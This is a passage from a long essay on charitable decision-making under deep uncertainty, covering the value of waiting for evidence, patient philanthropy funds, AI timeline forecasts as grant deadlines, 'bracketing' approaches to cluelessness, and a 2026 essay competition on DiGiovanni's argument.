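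A positive quasi-option value doesn't mean that the foundation should wait. If *d* is 0.75, the quasi-option value is 0.55, but waiting is worth 0.8 in total, less than the 1 from funding the clinics now. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve the land, whereas the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck calculate for firms is the net value of waiting. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but they differ here whenever *d* is above 0.

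The land example also makes waiting look safer than it usually is for a charity. Preserving the land leaves both uses available. A foundation that holds back money for clinics can fund them next year, but it can't treat the children who fell ill this year, so the delay is partly irreversible too. If the foundation can fund the clinics one year at a time and stop after bad news, the grant may be easier to undo than the delay.

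### How much delay the foundation can afford

With the 80% study, waiting is better than funding the clinics now if 3.2(1 − *d*) is above 1, which requires *d* to be below about 0.69. For a study with accuracy *a*, high enough to affect the decision, the condition is

(9*a* − 4)(1 − *d*) > 1.

| Accuracy of the study | Value of choosing after it, if delay costs nothing | Waiting is better if *d* is below |
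|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1 | never |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.80 |

Raising the study's accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the share of the opportunity that the foundation can accept losing by waiting, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only about four percentage points. Even a study that was always right wouldn't justify losing more than four-fifths of the opportunity.

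If the opportunity shrinks by 10% a year, the foundation can wait about eleven years for the 80% study but only about three for the 60% one. If it shrinks by 30% a year, the foundation can wait only about three years even for the 80% study.

These figures are for a delay that reduces the possible good and harm equally. Delay may reduce only the good, perhaps because fewer children will be left to help while the clinics would still discourage the government just as much from building its own health service. If the +10 shrinks and the −8 doesn't, the threshold for the 80% study falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

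### A fund designed to wait

Money that a foundation holds can also grow. Trammell is the best-known advocate of *patient philanthropy*, investing money now to give it away much later. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues that donors who wait can give more and draw on knowledge that nobody has yet.

If a foundation can't tell whether a project's expected value is positive or negative, waiting helps only if it learns more. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows by a factor of 1.63 in ten years. If clinics could expand in proportion, a foundation at even odds would do better to wait ten years whenever *d* was below 0.39, even if it learned nothing. But the foundation with credences of ⅓ and ⅔ values the clinics at −2 or +4, depending on which credence it uses. With 1.63 times as much money, these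 values become −3.3 and +6.5, so the foundation would still be undecided.

Trammell's formal work is about growth and patience. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders with fixed budgets who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the main equilibrium, even if their patience differs only slightly, the less patient funder pays for everything at first and the more patient one spends nothing until later. In Trammell's example, one funder is indifferent between building one school today and two in 20 years, while a more patient funder would prefer the two schools.

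In the model, a patient funder that provides only a tiny part of the cause's money would give up nearly its whole budget to escape a law forcing it to pay out every year. This is a striking argument for saving, but the model assumes that both funders already know how valuable the spending is, so it doesn't show whether a funder should wait to find out.

The argument from growth also assumes that opportunities don't become expensive too quickly. The post *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that long-term saving is worthwhile only if returns on capital exceed economic growth, unless the world is getting worse. If the poorest people become richer as fast as the foundation does, the larger sum may do no more good than the smaller one would have. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* defends saving but concedes that nobody has a simple model or an empirical finding on how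 the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The value of *d* for such grants is therefore a guess.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, runs a fund on these principles. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reported that the fund was starting with $1 million from early supporters. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now lists it at $3,249,320, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI. The money goes into a cheap global stock index fund. The managers will consider other investments at $10 million, roughly the size at which private equity becomes practical. The fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

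Until an exceptional opportunity comes along, the managers give away less than 1% of the fund each year, to gain experience and build a track record. The three grants on the fund's list, from 2023 to 2025, total $9,993, or about 0.3% of what it now holds.

These rules cover how the money should grow but don't specify the conditions for spending it. A committee that includes Trammell will decide when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity" has arrived. That leaves room for surprises, which is sensible for a fund that may last for centuries. But if the committee were clueless about every large project, it could wait indefinitely, like the simulated agent in *The Learning Trap* that never acted. The committee will learn something about choosing recipients from grants of a few thousand dollars, but very little about the long-run effects of spending millions.

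### Deadlines set by AI

The largest of the three grants, $5,393 in 2025, went to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. It supports research on *time horizons*, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would take to do them. Founders Pledge says this research informs decisions about the timing of AI safety work, so the fund, which exists to hold money for later, has paid for evidence about how long it can wait.

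Much AI safety research is useful only if people finish it before AI systems reach some level of ability. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that, after looking at METR's data, they lowered their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly shorter timelines again.

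*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence. The median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, which together with their 2050 date implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The definition is also demanding, because a system has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

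These forecasts conflict less than their dates make it seem, because they are about different milestones. A company might dismiss its last programmer in 2029 and still have no AI system better than most lawyers or architects at their work. The foundation has to decide which milestone would make its grant useless. Research on supervising AI programmers may be too late once companies depend on them, while a project on how the professions should use AI may have much more time.

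An illustrative grant shows what the dates imply. It has the same values as the clinics, and the foundation has to decide at the start of 2027 whether to wait two years for the 80% study. If the research does its good or harm evenly until a known deadline, the results are:

| Deadline | Years left | Share lost by waiting | Value of waiting | Value of funding now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | 1.5 | All | 0 | 1 |
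| Mid-2030 (Lifland) | 3.5 | 0.57 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 2047 (superforecasters) | 20 | 0.10 | 2.88 | 1 |
| 2050 (experts) | 23 | 0.09 | 2.92 | 1 |

The two AI Futures forecasters largely agree about AI, but the two years between their medians are enough to change the foundation's decision. The foundation should do the same thing whether it uses Lifland's date or the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though those dates are two decades apart.

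A funder with precise credences should average over the possible dates, though, rather than treat the median as the deadline. Let *p* be the probability that the deadline passes before the study is ready, and suppose that the delay otherwise reduces the value of the opportunity by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 2.88(1 − *p*), so it is better than funding now if *p* is below about 0.65. A foundation that thinks the research will probably be too late may still be right to wait, because so much of the grant's value comes from being able to turn it down. But with a 60% study, it should wait only if *p* is below about 0.21.

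Short timelines don't always favour spending now, either. In *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, Founders Pledge imagines two entrepreneurs who both worry about AI. Alex expects powerful AI soon, built with roughly today's methods, and is optimistic about current safety research. Alex therefore gives 80% to a fund that makes grants continuously and 20% to the patient fund. Bo expects powerful AI to work quite differently and doubts that current safety research will apply to it. Bo also thinks it could take people by surprise, so that enormous resources would be needed with little time left, and gives 80% to the patient fund. For Bo, waiting may make the money more useful, in which case *d* is negative.

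### Trustees who disagree about the deadline

A foundation may have no good grounds for choosing between a *d* of 0.1 and a *d* of 0.9. If its representor contains one function with each value, and both give even odds that the grant is good, its options are:

| Option | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the 80% study | 2.88 | 0.32 |
| Fund half now and decide on the rest later | 1.94 | 0.66 |
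| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits every option except refusing for good. Disagreement about how much would be lost by waiting is therefore enough to leave the choice between waiting and acting undecided, even when everyone agrees on how likely the grant is to do good. Under the status quo rule, the foundation keeps holding the money if that is the default. Under the worst-case rule, it should fund the grant now, because that option has the highest worst-case value, 1.

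Splitting the money, as Alex and Bo do, makes the outcome less extreme but doesn't remove the disagreement. Founders Pledge acknowledges that splitting also lowers expected value, since a donor who thought one fund even 2% better would maximize it by giving that fund everything. It recommends splitting anyway because it doubts that anyone can reliably estimate such a small difference.

The worst-case rule has the opposite result if the trustees also disagree about the sign of the grant. With credences of ⅓ and ⅔ that the grant is good, funding it now is worth −2 or +4, while waiting for the 80% study is worth 1.6(1 − *d*) or 4.8(1 − *d*). The lowest value of waiting is above 0 for any *d* below 1, so the rule requires the foundation to wait, however close the deadline is. Maximality still permits funding the grant now if *d* may be above 1/6, because on the optimistic function the delay could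 lose more value than the study adds.

The trustees could try to settle the argument about *d* by waiting a year to see how fast AI progresses. But that year is part of the delay. If *d* is 0.9, much of the opportunity may be gone by the time they agree.

### Does saving escape cluelessness?

In all these examples, waiting for a good study is better than refusing permanently on every function in the representor. But the arithmetic assumes that saving and research affect only the foundation's own grant, and DiGiovanni thinks this assumption hides the real problem. He accepts that saving has an advantage, since the saver may later find projects they think are better. But other people may follow the example and withhold money from an urgent project that might have done a great deal of good. Nobody knows how to weigh such effects, so he thinks it is also unknown whether saving is good or bad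 overall.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) says that a patient funder has to consider how its spending schedule changes everyone else's. In his 2024 model, the less patient funder spends more heavily at the start because it knows that the patient one will pay later. If some donors copy the saver and others take advantage of it, a foundation can't easily predict whether its saving will make the rest of the field spend more slowly or more quickly, which is a good example of complex cluelessness.

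The foundation's influence on other donors matters for the decision only if it is large enough. When *d* is 0.5, waiting for the 80% study is worth 1.6, which is 0.6 more than funding the clinics now. If the foundation's example stops another donor from making a grant worth anywhere from −3 to +3, waiting is worth between −1.4 and +4.6 and is no longer clearly better. If the example lowers the other donor's chance of giving by only ten percentage points, waiting is worth between 1.3 and 1.9 and is still better on every function.

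DiGiovanni's objection is therefore strongest against a fund that advertises itself and asks others to join, as the Patient Philanthropy Fund does. A foundation that quietly leaves its money in an account for two years will influence fewer people. (It may still have some influence through what it owns. Trammell notes that invested money can support companies that do harm, and a global stock index includes some of the largest developers of AI.)

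The objection applies to learning as well as saving. In August 2026, the comment *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argued against it more broadly than the reply about side effects described earlier. Knowledge, resources and staying alive are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. The commenter asks whether a machine that wanted to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe would be equally clueless if impartial altruists can't justify even learning. In other areas of life, people find some mixture of studying, resting and eating that serves them better than doing only one of these forever. The commenter sees no reason why impartial altruism should be an exception.

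DiGiovanni could reply, as he does to Ngo, that people judge learning in other areas by local aims. A doctor's reading about a new drug succeeds if it helps her patients, whatever its effects in the year 3000. The example of the paperclip machine gives the commenter little support, since a machine that cared about every paperclip in the universe might well be clueless too. The commenter treats that as a possible conclusion, though a very pessimistic one.

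But the commenter is right that DiGiovanni needs more than stories in which learning goes wrong. For a desk study, as for the old lady, stories in which things go well probably cancel them out. The commenter does concede that learning takes time and that it is unclear how to count its long-term effects on later choices. These concessions matter more if the research takes ten years instead of two.

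The remaining disagreement is about whether the 80% study could exist. If the study shows which grants are better overall, the foundation has a strong reason to wait for it, and small side effects won't change that. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can currently produce such evidence about total consequences. If he is right, the trustees have nothing to wait for, and leaving the money invested is another option they can't compare with making the grant.

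## Bed nets or AI safety, judged by the effects one can assess

Trustees who expect no better evidence about total consequences might stop asking for it. They know that bed nets save children's lives, and they don't know what nets or AI safety research will do to the distant future, so it seems natural to choose between the two on the basis of what they do know. The hard part is to say which effects a donor may set aside, and why. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose two precise rules for this and call the general idea *bracketing*. (DiGiovanni is one of the colleagues.)

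A consequentialist normally adds up each option's effects on everybody and compares the totals. Kollin and colleagues first divide each total among *beneficiaries*, which may be people or places and times, and ask for which beneficiaries the comparison is clear. It is clear for a beneficiary if no two functions in the representor rank the options in opposite orders for that beneficiary.

Their first example is Mogensen's choice between the nets and the wish. Suppose that future generations gain 50 if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 20% to 80% if the donor buys nets, because of their disputed effect on population:

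| | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

(The paper starts the range at 30%, but then the nets are never better for future generations and the comparison is clear.) Neither option is better in total. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

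### Individuals first or groups first

*Bottom-up bracketing* works like this:

1. Compare the options for each beneficiary separately.
2. Set aside everyone for whom the comparison is unclear.
3. Add up the effects on the rest and compare the totals.

*Top-down bracketing* starts from groups:

1. For every possible group of beneficiaries, add up the effects and check whether the comparison is clear for the group as a whole.
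2. Keep only the groups that are as large as possible, meaning that no larger group containing them also gives a clear comparison.
3. Prefer an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

Both versions favour the nets over the wish, but they give different results in another of the paper's examples, retold here as a choice between two aid programmes. The programmes' effects on Anna, Ben and Cara depend on who wins an election, and the trustees' credence *p* that the government will win may be anything from 0 to 1.

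| | Anna | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A, government wins | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Programme A, opposition wins | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Programme B, government wins | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Programme B, opposition wins | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Anna does better under A. For Ben, A is worth 10*p* and B is worth 20(1 − *p*), so A is better for him only if *p* is above ⅔. For Cara, A is better only if *p* is below ⅓. Under bottom-up bracketing, we therefore set Ben and Cara aside and choose A because it gives Anna one more unit. Under top-down bracketing, the comparison is clear for all three people together, since B is worth 20 and A is worth 11, so we choose B.

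Programme B has the larger total whoever wins. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version because it can recommend an option that is certain to have the smaller total, which violates a principle called *statewise dominance*. Using bottom-up bracketing only when the overall total is unclear does not fully repair it. If the programmes also affect a fourth person in a way nobody can assess, the total becomes unclear again and the restricted rule recommends A again, even though Ben and Cara together still do better under B.

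The top-down version also has an odd consequence. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gets the same as Anna, and the foundation has one office for Anna and Ben and another for Cara and Dan. Each office can assess only one of its two people, so each recommends A. Head office adds up the effects on all four people, finds that B is worth 20 and A 12, and overrules both offices. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because the effects on Ben and Cara give a strong reason for B only when someone considers them together.

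### Would Ben or Cara object?

In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the version that the paper rejects. The argument is that reasons to help come from individual people. Given what the trustees believe, Anna would beg them to choose A and would object to B. Ben and Cara would object to neither, because it is unclear which programme is better for each of them. If one person has a complaint against B and nobody has a complaint against A, impartial trustees should choose A. The larger total under B doesn't answer Anna's complaint, because a total isn't anybody's welfare.

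The post supports this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An endless line of people has exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive, and then each of them becomes 100 units better off. There is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looked only at the list of levels would see no improvement. Comparing person by person shows that everyone is much better off. But in Kagan's case everybody has a clear preference, so it doesn't show what to do about people like Ben and Cara. Impartial Partially grants that such cases don't establish bottom-up bracketing by themselves.

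Whether Ben and Cara have an objection also depends on whether they can make a deal. Suppose they agree before the election to share whatever either of them receives. Each then gets 5 under A and 10 under B, whoever wins, so both have a clear reason to ask for B. It would be strange if the trustees' duty to Anna depended on whether two other people had signed such an agreement.

One judge of the essay competition for which the post was written raised a different doubt, about how the argument identifies people. Let "Twiggy" be the name of whoever would receive 20 under programme B. Twiggy is Cara if the government wins and Ben if the opposition does, and in either case gets nothing under A. If the trustees count Anna, Twiggy and the remaining person as the three beneficiaries, the comparison is clear for each of them:

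| | Anna | Twiggy | The remaining person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Programme B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Bottom-up bracketing now chooses B. Impartial Partially could reply that Twiggy is a description and that only Ben and Cara are people. That reply is reasonable here, but donors usually know the people they help only by a description such as "the children whom these nets will save".

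DiGiovanni, another judge, said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he thinks moments in a person's life are a better unit than whole people.

### Setting aside without cancelling

Under bracketing, the donor gives no weight to the nets' effects on future generations, because those effects are good under some of the functions and bad under others. This holds even though future generations may gain or lose far more from the nets than any child does. The donor does not have to assume that the unknown effects cancel, an assumption that a single new consideration upset in the case of digital minds. Under bracketing, a new consideration changes nothing unless it makes the direction of the effects the same under all the functions.

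Clifton (2025), in an overview with the same main title as the paper, stresses that bracketing is also not a shortcut for maximising total expected value. It is a rival theory of what an altruist ought to do, and it can produce rankings that no set of totals could. Consider three more programmes from the paper, again with Anna and Ben:

| Programme | Anna | Ben, if the government wins | Ben, if the opposition wins |
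|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for Ben, so the choice depends on Anna, for whom X is better. It is also unclear whether Y or Z is better for Ben, and Y is better for Anna. But Z is better for Ben than X by 8 or 10, depending on who wins the election, and this outweighs Anna's loss of 2. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. This cycle could not occur if unknown effects simply cancelled, because each programme would then have a single value.

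The cycle exposes the trustees to a money pump like the one that took them from the nets with a bonus to the nets without it. Kollin and colleagues answer that trustees should compare whole plans. They should first discard any plan that at some point requires a choice whose total is clearly worse than that of another workable plan, then use bracketing only among the remaining plans, none of which gives up value for nothing. (If the trustees have to choose among X, Y and Z all at once, the paper's preferred rule permits any of them.) This answer works, but Kollin and colleagues acknowledge a gap that matters more to a foundation. Trustees might be able to learn something that would let them assess a beneficiary they now set aside, and the proposed rule may not require them to learn it even when they clearly should.

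DiGiovanni once doubted that bracketing could make a choice morally urgent, since the effects it sets aside still give reasons for and against that choice. Impartial Partially replies that the same is true of ordinary risk. Suppose saving a life also has an even chance of doing enormous good or enormous harm centuries later. People think they should save the life, although they know the distant effects will turn out to matter far more. DiGiovanni calls this a fair point, though a verdict from bracketing still feels weightier to him in some cases than in others. It feels weighty enough when he is deciding whether to spare someone he loves some pointless pain.

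### What if AI kills the children under the nets?

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people can usually assess a grant's effects over the next few years but usually not over the next few thousand. Some longtermists reply that certain events would make the distant future predictable. Human extinction would make it worse, and a benevolent superintelligence might make it better. Kollin and colleagues answer that people can know the value of such an event without knowing how to bring it about or prevent it. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon, and even publicising a danger could give someone the idea of causing it.

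A commenter on Clifton's overview objects that many people who worry about AI expect it to kill everyone fairly soon, including the children who received the nets. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a four-year-old who gets a net this year will still be in primary school when AI companies no longer need human programmers. A donor can't set this risk aside as a distant one, because it affects the same people whose welfare the donor claims to be able to assess.

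An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. At a cost near the top of GiveWell's 2018 range, $1 billion spent on nets prevents about 300,000 deaths. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that $1 billion of research would change everyone's risk of dying in one by the same amount, and that the donor sets future generations aside:

| Change in each person's risk, in percentage points | Expected lives saved by the research | Choice under bracketing |
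|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.01 to 0.05 | 800,000 to 4 million | Research |
| Falls by 0.001 to 0.003 | 80,000 to 240,000 | Nets |
| Falls by 0.001 to 0.05 | 80,000 to 4 million | Either |
| Anything from a rise of 0.02 to a fall of 0.05 | −1.6 million to 4 million | Nets |

The two versions agree in every row. In the bottom row, for almost everyone alive, it is unclear whether the research would help them. The exceptions are the 300,000 children whom the nets would save. The choice therefore depends on their interests, and the donor buys nets even though the research might save 4 million people.

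The commenter needs the top row to be right. DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't follow just because AI may kill people soon. He says someone has to name a grant that lowers the risk in expectation, and he doubts that anyone can, for the reasons he gave about control research. The grant must also do more for the people and animals whose welfare can be assessed than any alternative would, and he expects the best work on animal welfare to be hard to beat, though he is less confident of this. So the two disagree about whether AI safety research is more likely to help than to harm, as Greaves and MacAskill do with DiGiovanni, rather than about near and distant effects. A donor who is sure that the research helps enough can accept bracketing and fund it without counting anyone who isn't yet born.

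If the only alternative to funding the research is refusing the grant, bracketing doesn't require refusal either. The comparison in the bottom row is then unclear for everybody, so nobody is left to count and neither version gives a verdict.

### Whose welfare can a donor assess?

The example assumes that the donor knows which 300,000 children the nets will save, but in practice a donor knows only who will get a net. At $4.50 each, $1 billion buys about 740 nets for every death prevented, so a net lowers one child's risk of death by about 0.14 percentage points. Suppose the research could lower everyone's risk by as much as 0.2 points or could raise it. Then it is unclear which grant is better even for a child who would sleep under a net, and bottom-up bracketing, applied to these children, no longer supports the nets. It still supports them if the beneficiary is described as "a child whom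 the nets will save". Unlike Twiggy, this case is not artificial, and anyone who uses bracketing to defend the nets needs to justify describing the beneficiary that way.

Dividing effects by person can also exclude a harm that nobody disputes. In one commenter's example, an act gives you a snack now and leaves broken glass in the ground that will very probably injure someone in a hundred years. It also slightly changes the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years, and nobody can tell in which direction. The person who steps on the glass might have to live under the dictatorship, so it is unclear whether the act is good or bad for them overall. Under bracketing, we ignore all the effects on this person, including the injury, and should do the act for the sake of the snack. The commenter would rather separate effects by how imprecise their probabilities are, which would mean counting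 the injury and ignoring only the dictatorship. That seems closer to what people mean when they say they will decide on what they know. But it would need a rule for how much imprecision is too much, which Kollin and colleagues avoid needing.

Future people pose a harder problem. Some people will exist only if the donor buys nets, and others only if the donor funds research. If someone who never exists has a welfare of zero, each person in these groups who would be happy has a clear interest in the grant that leads to their existence. Neither version of bracketing can set all these people aside, and nobody knows which group counts for more, so the donor is clueless again.

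Clifton's overview suggests that dividing the future into places and times would avoid this. A given valley in the year 3000 may contain a happy person whichever grant the donor makes. The donor can't tell which grant makes that more likely, so they can set the valley aside without asking who would live there. But people matter morally, not the places they live in. Clifton concedes that units with little moral appeal may be the only ones that give donors guidance. He is still open to the idea that places and times are the best units available.

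In the comments on the competition essay, Clifton raised the problem of future people with Impartial Partially, who denies that people who never exist have any level of welfare, even zero. On this view, a happy person who might exist has no complaint about not being created, but someone created with a terrible life does have a complaint. Suppose a grant saves Mel from malaria, a benefit of 5, and has an unknown probability of bringing Alice into existence with a welfare of −10. The expected total could be anywhere from −5 to +5, so it is permissible either to make the grant or not. Impartial Partially thinks this is the right answer and that a theory should not offer guidance where the reasons themselves are unclear. This view is respectable, but it gives up much of the practical appeal of bracketing, since real grants may well help some distant people and harm others, as DiGiovanni expects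 the malaria charity to do.

Near-term effects can conflict too. Bed nets may increase the suffering of farmed animals if the people they save eat meat. In another of Clifton's examples, a campaign against eating meat spares farmed animals but may leave more habitat for wild ones, whose lives may be worse than not existing. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict if the campaign is better for one of the largest groups with a clear comparison, which includes the farmed animals, but worse for another, which includes the wild animals. Clifton warns that donors who adopt bracketing would still have to think about knock-on effects.

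### Setting aside a whole moral view

The best-motivated versions of bracketing may leave donors clueless, so DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025) applies the idea to normative views instead of effects. A *normative view* here is a moral theory together with standards for forming beliefs and making decisions, and the paper is about people who give weight to more than one. An impartial consequentialist with imprecise credences can't say that kicking a puppy is wrong. An onlooker might be so upset that she works harder at her job in AI safety, and nobody knows whether that would be good or bad on balance. But most people also give some weight to views that plainly forbid kicking puppies, such as "follow your conscience", and it would be odd if those views had no influence.

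On a popular approach to moral uncertainty, however, they may have none. It scores each option under every view and averages the scores by the weight of the views. Suppose a foundation gives 90% of its weight to the impartial view and 10% to a duty to help people in urgent need:

| View | Weight | How much better the nets are than the research |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial, with imprecise credences | 0.9 | −100 to +100 |
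| Duty to help people in urgent need | 0.1 | +5 |
| Weighted total | | −89.5 to +90.5 |

Because one view gives no clear comparison, the whole calculation gives none either. *Metanormative bracketing* applies the top-down procedure to views instead of people. One finds the largest sets of views that together give a clear comparison, then chooses the option that all those sets favor. The only such set here contains the duty to people in urgent need, so the foundation should buy nets.

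A small change in the weights can reverse this. Suppose the trustees move 5% of the total weight from the impartial view to a view with precise credences, on which the research is better by 1,000. The largest set with a clear comparison now contains this view and the duty to people in urgent need. Its weighted total is 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.5, so the foundation should fund the research. DiGiovanni resists this result by denying that the 1,000 and the 5 are on the same scale. He considers the reasons for having precise credences about the far future so weak that large numbers derived from them shouldn't dominate. He adds that disagreeing would not be obviously unreasonable, and many longtermists will disagree.

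The result may also depend on how people divide up their views. In an example that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. If she counts herself as part consequentialist and part virtue ethicist, either choice is permissible. If she splits each of these into two narrower views, with the same total weight, only one choice is permissible. DiGiovanni leaves open how serious this problem is, but argues that no sensible way of dividing views would permit kicking the puppy.

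Impartial Partially also objects that, under the top-down procedure, a view that can't rank two options by itself can still influence the choice if combining it with other views gives a clear result. The post argues that a view that gives no reason to object to either option should have no influence, and that the bottom-up procedure is therefore better for views as well as for people.

Metanormative bracketing would let a foundation reject an obviously cruel project, or choose bed nets over AI safety research, without first determining how its choice will affect the distant future. The foundation still could not claim that buying nets has better consequences overall, and the method changes nothing for a foundation whose only aim is the impartial good.

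The answer can also depend on how much a decision takes away from helping people whose welfare can be assessed. DiGiovanni thinks that someone choosing a career may follow the near-term view, because they could spend those years helping such people instead of working on the far future. If a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, giving it takes little away from that help, so he thinks one should give the advice one's longtermist views recommend. A foundation could likewise spend its whole budget on bed nets and still answer the safety team's questions with its best guess about the long run.

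## The 2026 prize for refuting the argument

A funder that worries about DiGiovanni's argument can pay people to look for mistakes in it. Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker whose grants director is Clifton, funded an essay competition for this on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2026. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026) asked for critiques of DiGiovanni's conclusion that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. Entrants could attack a premise, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, or accept the conclusion and say what an altruist should do anyway.

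The three best essays would receive $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000, and the best comments would share up to $2,000. The organisers also offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional essay, which had to contain either a solution as promising as bracketing or an objection that gave an impartial altruist good reason to reject the conclusion. EA Forum's *CFP* (2026) advertised the competition to academic philosophers, and several entered.

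The organisers received 76 essays and published about 30 for discussion. According to *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries*, they left out essays that didn't engage enough with DiGiovanni's posts, and some AI-generated ones that were hard to read. On 29 August, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* that Elliott Thornley had won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Magnus Vinding and Impartial Partially, the defender of bottom-up bracketing, tied for second place and received $1,500 each. The prizes totalled $7,000, including $1,500 for comments.

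Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which is still open. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays, but Aldred and Tremlett report that their minds "have not been significantly changed".

The judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen. A commenter on the announcement had asked whether it was strange for someone to judge attacks on his own argument alongside his co-author. Aldred agreed that this wasn't ideal, but said he had tried and failed to recruit other experts and that Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's posts. That is true, but Mogensen had argued that a donor need not prefer charities that provide bed nets to charities that grant wishes, so all three judges had published work that defends cluelessness or starts from it. Vinding entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with each of them before and thought blind review would be fairer. Aldred admits that he hadn't thought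 of blind review when he designed the competition.

### A coin toss that beats a safe option

Thornley's essay is about choices with at least three options. Suppose a foundation's representor contains two functions, and the foundation can fund project A, fund project B or do something safer:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
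| Safe option | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Without the last row, maximality permits everything, because neither project is better than the safe option on both functions. But the foundation can always toss a coin, then fund A on heads and B on tails. This plan, which Thornley calls a *mixed action*, is worth 5 on both functions, so maximality now forbids the safe option. The foundation therefore has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another, contrary to DiGiovanni's claim that nobody ever does.

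If the safe option were worth 6 on both functions, the coin toss would not beat it. A biased coin wouldn't either, because any bias that raises the value on one function lowers it on the other.

Holding the money can be the safe option, but not when choosing randomly between two grants has positive expected value on every credence function. Elga's two bets were worth +12.50 and −7.50 at one end of the range of credences, and −5 and +10 at the other. If a foundation could afford only one of two grants with these values, tossing a coin between them would have an expected value of 2.50 on every function, so it shouldn't hold the money. It could also split the money equally between them, with the same expected value, if half a grant does half as much good.

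Only some pairs of opposing projects rule out holding the money. In Mogensen's choice, the nets were worth +42 on the first function and −38 on the second, and the imagined family-planning programme was worth −40 and +36. Choosing between them at random, whatever the odds, is not better than holding the money on both functions. If family planning were worth +37 on the second function, a 49% chance of funding nets and a 51% chance of funding family planning would be worth +0.18 on the first function and +0.25 on the second, which would rule out holding the money.

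Thornley's general result is that some mixed action beats any option that isn't best on at least one function in the representor, counting averages of its functions as members. The safe option worth 6 isn't the best on either function in the table, but it is the best on the function halfway between them, where each project is worth 5. Trustees considering holding their money should therefore ask whether any function in their representor implies that every grant they could make would do harm, because if one does, a coin toss between grants can't rule out holding.

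Thornley thinks that many ordinary options are not best on any function. For a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish to be a donor's best option, careful reflection would have to favour $5 over both $4.99 and $5.01, and it is hard to see how it could. He concludes that some mixed action is better than giving $5, although the donor may be unable to say which. A commenter found a gap in this test. An option is never best only if something else is always *better*, and if a cent makes no difference, $5 may tie with $4.99 and $5.01.

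Thornley advises choosing an option that is the single best on at least one probability function. The donor can use whichever function they would give if forced to state exact probabilities. This is close to the stricter rule that Mogensen considered, and Thornley says it takes a clueless person almost back to picking a probability function and maximising expected value.

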